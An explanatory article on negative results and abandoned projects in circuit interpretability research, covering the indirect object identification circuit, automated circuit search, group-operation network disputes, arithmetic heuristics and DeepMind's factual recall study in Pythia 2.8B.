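# Negative results and abandoned projects in circuit interpretability research

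## What a circuit search does and when it counts as a success

Circuit interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit, and working out what algorithm that part runs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to reverse-engineer neural networks into something a person can follow. Most circuit research now studies language models, which take in a text and predict the next word or word fragment (a token).

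Many of these attempts fail. A search may turn up hundreds of components that each matter slightly, an explanation may fail a stricter test, or the people involved may drop the project. A negative result is a finding that an expected circuit, explanation or method did not hold up under a stated test, and researchers write up few of them. Whether a search failed depends on the standard for success. Since 2022, the field's standard example of success has been a circuit that lets a small language model work out who received a drink.

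### The model as a graph

Almost every current language model is a transformer. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what information it copies. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately. Every head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so an early component can directly affect a much later one.

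The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the field's early work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. For a network of this shape, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for one behaviour.

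### The steps of a search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that several earlier projects had followed. Researchers start with a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric for it. In one of the paper's examples, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small handles ranges of years. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with 18 or a larger number. The metric is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the others. Researchers also need a second set of prompts that match the first in wording but lack the crucial information. In this study, the start year in those prompts ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings.

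Researchers next choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head or MLP, or a single neuron. They can also treat the same head at two token positions as two nodes.

The researcher then intervenes on the model's components. A component's activation is the output it produces on a given prompt. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value on the matched prompt, and checks how the measure changes. If the preference for later years collapses, that component was carrying something the task needs. Ablation means replacing a component's output to delete its contribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the usual replacement values. Zero is the simplest, but it is arbitrary and can push the model into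 states it never normally enters. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, as in activation patching. Both of these delete only what varies across the reference prompts. For example, a head that always signals "a name comes next" still does so, and loses only the information about which name.

The researcher usually begins at the output, finds the components that feed it directly, then the components that feed those, and discards whatever makes no difference. To check the finished circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and sees how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The degree of match is the circuit's faithfulness, commonly reported as the share of the full model's score that the circuit recovers.

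Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and provisionally removes each edge. After each removal it measures how far the model's predictions are from the original ones, and leaves the edge out if the removal increased that distance by less than a chosen threshold. On the year task ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had already found. The resulting graph shows which components are connected but not what each one does. Conmy and colleagues left people to form and test hypotheses about that, so an automated search can return a tidy subgraph that nobody can explain.

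### Features in place of heads and neurons

Heads and neurons are often poor units for an explanation, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, with some interference. A feature here is a property of the input that has its own direction in the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

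A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of those features make sense to a reader, but that alone is weak evidence about how the model works. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can have a clear meaning, or be useful for steering the model, without being a variable the model uses in its computation.

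SAEs also leave the MLPs opaque, since the path from one feature to a later one may run through many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this by training transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's input-output behaviour with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. The strength of a connection between two transcoder features then splits into a fixed part that can be read from the weights and a part that depends on the prompt. A cross-layer transcoder writes to several later layers.

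*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on one another. When the researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, it gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The graphs account for the difference with "error nodes", which have no interpretation. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it on that model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), for example, the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas passed through features for Texas. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. These first graphs took the attention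 patterns as given, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later tried to explain them.

### Indirect object identification

The standard example predates these feature methods and uses attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the indirect object minus its raw score for the subject (John). The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right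 name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The matched prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name stood out as the answer.

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along routes that reach a chosen later component without passing through other heads.

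| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on the same position by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
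| Name Mover | 3 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular Name Movers are out of action |

The team tested the labels as well as the heads. To check that Name Movers copy names in general, they fed each head a name directly and checked whether that name was among its five top-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other labels were looser. The team found the Backup Name Movers only because they ablated all three Name Movers at once, expecting the behaviour to break, and the logit difference fell by just 5%. Later researchers also redescribed one of the Negative Name Movers as a "copy-suppression" head, an identification that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits to McDougall and colleagues.

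Wang and colleagues then ran three tests on the circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C when everything outside it is mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if the gap between its performance and the full model's, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. This circuit's gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. The test is easy to pass, since a cruder circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a gap of only 0.1.

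A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. To test for this, researchers remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and check whether the two still behave alike, which means that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. There are too many sets to try them all, so the team tested a selection. The gap stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team built K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning. The best-known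 circuit in the field is therefore incomplete by this test, as the paper that introduced it reports.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|, the change in score from removing v after K has been removed, is large. All 26 heads passed, though for some of them the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

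The circuit also implied that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When an extra sentence in the middle mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

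### What the 26 heads leave out

The team could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They found what they called a distributed behaviour, in which many components each contribute a little and no small group is responsible. They suspected that most language model behaviour is like this. They had picked IOI largely because it looked crisp and algorithmic, so it was a favourable case to begin with.

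The circuit contains no MLPs either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP after the first. But when they removed all eleven of those later MLPs, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, meaning the model now favoured John. They left the MLPs' role for future work.

The main results are also averages. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40% across prompts, and the team had no good explanation for this. They thought it likely that each template used a slightly different circuit and that the one they found was the most active over the whole set.

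Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a harsher check soon afterwards, a method for testing an interpretation as a whole. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain activations could be replaced with values from other inputs without changing the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes those replacements and checks whether the behaviour persists. One of the IOI paper's authors applied it to the published circuit and posted the results in an online comment. When the MLPs could act as black boxes anywhere along the circuit's paths, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference. In a stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. The logit difference also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 around means of 1.85 and 0.83. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed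 model picked the wrong name on about a fifth of prompts in the first version and a third in the second.

The figures of 87%, 50% and 22% all describe the same 26 heads. The paper's faithfulness test checks only the list of heads and allows any interactions among them, whereas the scrubbing runs also check the proposed connections between them. How successful the IOI circuit is therefore depends on how much of the claim a test covers.

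Whether a circuit counts as faithful also depends on the prompts. Miller and colleagues found the circuit faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the circuit with the model on a million pairs of inputs and found that the size of the worst mismatches varied considerably with the object and place mentioned in the sentence. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit scored about 96% on their measure of faithfulness and chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but it reproduced only 15% of the model's errors. On a fresh set of prompts, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, with almost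 no loss elsewhere.

A circuit can thus be much bigger when it has to account for more of the behaviour, and much smaller when the question is less demanding. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied the last-token outputs of some heads from one prompt to another, and looked for the smallest set of heads that was enough to switch GPT-2 small to the first prompt's answer. Three or four heads are enough, depending on how often the switch has to work. They also compared training runs of another language model that differed only in their random seed. One run, with 99% accuracy, carried the answer to a task in a single head, and another, with 97% accuracy, carried it in five.

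## Kinds of negative result

The IOI search produced a short list of heads, a role for most of them, and an account that passed several tests. Other searches fall short of this result in at least five ways, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| Outcome | Definition | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null result | The circuit scores no better on a stated measure than a matched baseline, such as a random set of components of the same size | Choosing components this way had no detectable benefit for that purpose | That the model has no circuit for the behaviour |
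| Method failure | A method misses a circuit for which there is independent evidence | The method, with those settings, is unreliable on that task | Anything about the model |
| Unreadable circuit | A subgraph is faithful but too large or diffuse for anyone to say what its parts do, and smaller subgraphs are not faithful | The behaviour is spread over many units of the kind studied | That no short description exists in other units, such as features |
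| Unexplained components | Interventions show that certain components matter, but no account of what they compute holds up on new inputs | Some of the work happens in those components | That nobody could explain them |
| Revised explanation | Later work contradicts or replaces part of a published account | At least one claim in the account was wrong or incomplete | That the original observations were wrong |

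In all five cases, somebody ran a test and got an answer. A team that drops a project for lack of time or interest may have no answer, so the decision to stop is not itself a negative result, though the team's notes may contain one.

### Circuits against matched baselines

How much we can learn from a null result depends on the baseline. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library for finding circuits and using them to modify a model. One such use is selective fine-tuning, where a researcher trains only the circuit's weights and freezes the rest. If the circuit really is the part of the model that does a task, training it should help more than training the same number of randomly chosen weights.

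Seth and colleagues trained parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Each run used the same 500 examples and trained only the 30% of the model that a given method ranked highest. The best circuit method reached 69.7% accuracy and its random control reached 66.7%, a difference of nine questions out of 300. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, the average difference was −0.1 percentage points, and they report a null result.

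Without the random control, the experiment would have looked like a success. Training the circuit appears to raise accuracy by 28 points, from 41.3%, and to protect the model's general command of language. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, started at 11.05. It rose to between 14.2 and 22.0 when the team trained every weight, but only to between 12.0 and 14.1 when they trained a circuit. The random selections did just as well, at 11.7 to 13.9. The protection came from freezing 70% of the model, regardless of which weights were frozen.

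A circuit can identify the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and still be a poor guide to which weights to train, so these results do not show that the library's circuits are spurious. In another experiment, the team found circuits for IOI and the year-comparison task in six models, and all twelve reproduced the behaviour better than random subgraphs of the same size. That experiment used different tasks and models, so the two results do not conflict.

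Pruning gave a less clear result, which depended on the circuit method and the baseline. The team deleted 30% of the same Llama model, using various methods to choose what to delete, and measured how much of its BoolQ accuracy remained. One circuit method preserved 98.6%, far more than random deletion (51.9%) but slightly less than Taylor, a conventional method that estimates how much each deletion would hurt the model's predictions. Taylor preserved 102.7%, meaning the pruned model did slightly better than the original. Two other circuit methods preserved 57.1% and 50.2%, about the same as random deletion.

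Faithfulness did not help in choosing among the methods. Across ten methods, those with more faithful circuits tended to prune worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. That figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues warn that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks.

### Failures of the method, and circuits too large to read

A negative result counts as a method failure only if we know from other work that there was a circuit to find. IOI in GPT-2 small is a good test because its circuit has already been published. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on it and compared each method's top components with 15 heads from that circuit. Three related methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once, scored a perfect 1.00 on the library's patching test and found nine or ten of the 15 heads. Each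 took one to two and a half minutes. ACDC, the automated search that had done well on the year task, took 55 minutes, scored 0.21 and found two of the heads.

Someone who had run only ACDC might have concluded that GPT-2 small has no compact circuit for IOI. Seth and colleagues attributed ACDC's poor score to their own protocol, which forced its output into a fixed number of components even though ACDC keeps however many edges pass its threshold. For an unstudied behaviour, there would be no published circuit to reveal the problem.

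Another of the six, CD-T, is harder to classify. It scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, yet twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, and none are among the 15 published heads. Judged against the published circuit, CD-T failed completely. But that circuit leaves out the MLPs, which the model also depends on, so CD-T may have found part of the mechanism that the published circuit omits.

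A circuit's size can mislead in a similar way. On Llama-3.2-1B, one of the library's faithful IOI circuits contained 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs. When the team divided the model more finely, the circuit had 825,754 of 1,179,648 units. Nobody could read a circuit that large, but the team had fixed its size in advance by setting the software to keep 70% of the model. To show that a behaviour is diffuse, researchers have to shrink the circuit and find that it stops working. Researchers studying how models recall facts encountered this more persistent kind of diffuseness.

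### Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads

Researchers can also find a manageable number of components and then fail to explain them. In 2023 it was unclear whether circuit methods would work on large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from selecting the right answer to giving its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version mostly lacked this skill. It scored 26% when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, while the large model scored 68%.

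The search for components succeeded. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When the team copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into the run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's letter.

The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it. To learn how these heads pick out the label, the team collected their queries and keys over 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and looked for the directions in which the remainder varied most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation, and the heads worked as well as before when the team discarded everything else. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

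The centres of any four clusters fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so it is unremarkable that three dimensions are enough here. The result does show that the heads make little use of any other differences between prompts. It doesn't establish what the clusters represent, which might be a position in a list ("the second option") that would carry over to other labels, or the letter B itself.

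Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts:

- **Different punctuation, or no introductory sentence:** the three-dimensional version worked as before.
- **Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P:** it recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by the model's loss.
- **The numbers 1 to 4 as labels:** the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Chinchilla itself did badly on these questions, so this version is weaker evidence about the heads.

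The clusters therefore seem to mix position with letter identity. The team described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that variable names such as "item_nums" were only roughly right. They thought the discrepancies would matter for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C and D.

These heads are a mild case of unexplained components, since the account works on ordinary questions and partly works beyond them. Lieberum and colleagues also traced the components that feed the correct letter heads only in outline, because that was not their focus. This second gap is unfinished work rather than evidence that the rest of the circuit resists explanation.

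### The dispute over group operations

An explanation can also look complete but turn out not to be, even when the network is tiny. Shuffling five objects twice gives the same result as some single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles, or permutations, form a group called S5 when combined this way. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, a and b, and output the combined permutation ab.

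Their explanation relied on representation theory, a branch of mathematics in which a matrix ρ(g) stands for each permutation g. Multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

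The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. The evidence looked strong. Traces from just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the main network's outputs. The team also reported finding the matrices in the weights and their products in the hidden neurons. Deleting the parts of the network that the team considered noise did not hurt performance.

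Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. On their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the answer, such as whether it puts object 5 in position 1. The neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when the fact is true. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and together they identify any permutation. The permutations that share one of these facts form a coset.

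Stander and colleagues then reviewed the earlier evidence. The deletions fitted both accounts. The traces in the outputs did too, because a network that counts shared cosets would produce the same correlation. But the researchers could not find the matrices in the weights or matrix multiplication in the neurons, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1.

The team's own account also explained a strange result. The hidden neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, which loses information if all that matters is whether the two numbers cancel. When the team replaced this rule with the absolute value, average loss across 128 networks fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion, which the matrix account does not predict.

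Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each side was partly right. They examined 100 networks trained on S5, and in all of them each neuron drew on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and responded to cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Neither earlier paper had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer.

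The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. One common representation of S5 has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and permuting the five objects permutes the vectors. A full circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 neurons. This also explained why networks in the first paper had learned this representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

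Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal one's. From this it derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. With the new explanation, it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, an average of 50.4%, and computing it took about a third of the time needed to check every input. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half the networks they trained.

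A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices that may make the guarantee too low. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier paper's interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence that an explanation was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

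"Revised" therefore describes this case better than "overturned". The observations about single neurons survived, but the claims to have found the whole algorithm did not. Stander and colleagues had said that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks. Both papers had passed peer review, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with the dispute to argue that the field needs continuing review after publication.

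Later theoretical work supports some of what survived. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a similar two-layer network almost certainly settles on a single representation, and that its weights take a particularly simple form (rank one). Wu and colleagues had found the same form in their trained networks. The proof is for neurons that square their input, and its full account of how neurons combine covers only groups in which the order of composition does not matter, which excludes S5.

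### Is a messy mechanism a failure?

The S5 networks had a neat mathematical structure to discover, but a language model's method for a task may not. If it doesn't, a correct description of it would be untidy too.

Arithmetic is the best test case. Two earlier groups had located the components that language models use for it, but had not explained how those components produce the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied this question in four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer.

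Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many respond to simple patterns. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each slightly raise the score of the right number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They listed types of pattern and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type.

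A long enough list of patterns will match many neurons by chance, so that 91% is not decisive. The ablations are better evidence. When the team removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a bigger drop than on other prompts. The team also used the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons mattered for it. Removing those neurons hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons tied to other patterns.

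This result is negative only for someone who expected a tidy procedure like column addition. It fits none of the five kinds of failure. The circuit has thousands of neurons, but people can understand it because a short list of pattern types covers most of them. Unlike the account of Chinchilla's heads, the description also correctly predicted the effects of new interventions. A messy mechanism counts as a failure when its description can't make such predictions or is as long as the list of neurons it was meant to explain.

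The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues first guessed that the model gets a sum wrong when too few heuristics apply to it, but more applied to the wrong sums than to the right ones. They then found that on wrong sums the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This fits their account but does little to predict which sums the model will get wrong. They also point out that they chose the pattern types themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find natural. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

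Later papers have kept heuristics as an explanation without agreeing that they are a full explanation. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposed a much simpler rule for addition. Language models write the leftmost digit first, while carries come from the right, and the paper argued that the models guess the carry by looking one digit ahead. The guess is less reliable with more numbers to add, which accounted for the models' falling accuracy. In the same month, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposed the rival account stated in its title. Nikankin and colleagues had already discussed evidence for wave-like features of numbers and judged them to be one part of a larger mechanism. In June 2025, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether a Llama model of the same size adds step by step or by matching patterns.

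*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare quantities with different units, uses the term most cautiously. It starts from the structure of the task instead of from neurons, and tests which of several candidate rules best predicts the model's behavior. It notes that its methods cannot rule out exact computation, and that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation. If so, finding a faithful bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B would not show that the model lacks an algorithm for arithmetic, and it would be even weaker evidence about newer models.

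## Circuits spread over many components: the factual recall project

A model can do arithmetic with rough rules because properties of numbers, such as size and parity, bear on the answer. But an athlete's name reveals little about their sport, so a model that gets the sport right must mostly have memorised it. In December 2023, four researchers at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), five linked posts about their attempt to work out how a language model looks up such facts. The posts are the most detailed published account of a circuit search that fell short. The researchers identified the layers that do the lookup but could not explain how those layers do it.

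### The task

Most earlier circuits, including the one for IOI, consist of a few attention heads. The team wanted a circuit in which many neurons each contribute a little, and expected factual recall to be one. A model benefits from storing as many facts as it can, so training should lead it to pack them into the same neurons through superposition. A model must also combine the tokens in a name, because Adam Smith has little in common with Adam Driver or Will Smith.

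The team chose Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, because it was the smallest they found that could do the task for a large number of athletes. Each prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished one, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The right answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. The worked example improved Pythia's performance, and using golf avoided favouring any of the three answers.

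The Google DeepMind team chose the 1,500 athletes from a list of several thousand, keeping those for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. If Pythia had guessed at random for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, about 333 of its answers would have been correct and, without the threshold, would have looked like stored facts. The threshold reduces this bias but does not remove it. It also means that the full model scores 100% by construction and that the results concern facts Pythia recalls confidently.

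### Cutting the model down to five layers

The team worked backwards from the answer, using path patching with prompts about athletes from other sports. Only a few attention heads had much direct effect on the output. They mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, which suggested that the sport was already available at that token. One head in layer 16 mattered most, and several of the others relied on its output.

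This let the team replace everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of the activations that gives a score for each sport. They took its weights from the layer-16 head, so they did not have to train it. They applied the readout to earlier layers to see when the sport became available. By layer 6 (counting from zero), the readout was right about 90% of the time.

Next they deleted the rest of the prompt, leaving only the name, and ablated the attention heads from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy fell with each simplification:

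| What remained of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers 0–15 and the readout | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLPs up to layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

The Google DeepMind team simplified the problem further for athletes whose names have exactly two tokens. For these athletes, the input to layer 2 is roughly the sum of two vectors, one looked up from the first name and one from the surname. The team could therefore study a reduced model in which five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons process the two vectors, and a readout picks one of three sports. This model was right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set, where chance is 33%. A classifier trained on the summed name vectors alone reached about 50%, so most of the accuracy above chance comes from the five layers.

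The circuit's boundary is partly a matter of convention. Accuracy rises gradually with each added layer, and the team stopped adding layers when the gains began to shrink, though they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a paper on removing facts from models, repeated part of this analysis on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In all three, the sport became much easier to read between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. But attention heads after layer 2 also affected it, so the clean division between gathering the name and looking up the fact may not hold outside Pythia.

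### Could single neurons recognise each name?

A neuron can compute a logical AND of two tokens. Suppose its input is 1 for "Michael" plus 1 for "Jordan" minus 1, and its output is zero unless the input is positive. It is then active only when both tokens are present. Giving each athlete a separate neuron would be wasteful, so the team considered a version in which each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to the nonexistent Tim Jordan. Because each neuron covers a different set of athletes, these errors would largely cancel out, while the contributions to the right answer would add up.

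The team called this single-step detokenization. It implies that neurons read the name and write out every stored fact about the person, with no intermediate steps. The team tested three of its predictions.

The team tested the hypothesis that the five MLP layers work independently by mean-ablating the connections between each pair of layers, leaving their direct effects on the output intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2, so later layers do use what earlier ones produce. This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. If layer 2 always made the same change to the name vectors, such as doubling the surname's vector, later layers could come to depend on that change without any real intermediate step.

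The hypothesis predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. To test this, the team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could recall, including his college's state, his team and his shirt number. They ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on recall of each fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only moderate correlation was between the year he joined the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. This is fairly direct evidence against the hypothesis, though it comes from one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is ablated.

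**The neurons that write the answer should do the combining themselves.** To measure combination, the team compared a neuron's value for Michael Jordan with its average values for other people called Michael, other people called Jordan, and people with neither name:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) − (other first name, Jordan) + (neither)

The excess is zero if the neuron just adds up evidence from the two names. It is 1 for a perfect AND (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and −1 for an OR (1 − 1 − 1 + 0). The team measured it before and after each neuron's activation function to tell whether the neuron had combined the names or had received them already combined. In the median case, only about 23% of the excess reaching the readout came from neurons that combined the names and wrote directly to the readout. The calculation required many subjective choices about filtering and averaging.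 The team reported that the result was robust to these choices, but warned against relying on such a complicated experiment.

The three tests have different weaknesses and agree with one another, so the strong form of single-step detokenization is very probably false for Pythia.

### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The next hypothesis started from a problem with adding name vectors together. Suppose a neuron adds up evidence from first names and surnames, and is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It must then also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A model could avoid this by first hashing each full name, which means scrambling it into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token. Later layers could then map the scrambled names to sports.

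In its strong form, this "hash and lookup" hypothesis says that the early layers scramble every name in the same way, whether or not it belongs to a known athlete. All the stored knowledge would be in the later layers. The evidence was mixed:

- **When the sport appears.** If the early layers only scramble, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) should do no better at finding the sport during those layers, then suddenly improve. Its accuracy on held-out names instead rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5.
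- **Known and unknown names.** Pure scrambling should treat them alike. The MLPs in fact gave larger outputs for known names, even in layer 1.
- **Additive structure.** The team took two known athletes, swapped their surnames, and compared the average MLP output for the real pair with that for the swapped pair. On a scale where 0 means the layer preserves the sum of the two names and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than random ones, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. With shuffled weights, they scored 0.2 to 0.4.

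The first two results refute the strong form. The third is consistent with scrambling, but any MLP that computes a nonlinear function will break up sums to some extent. The comparison with shuffled weights suggests that training increased this effect, but it doesn't show that scrambling is the layers' main function.

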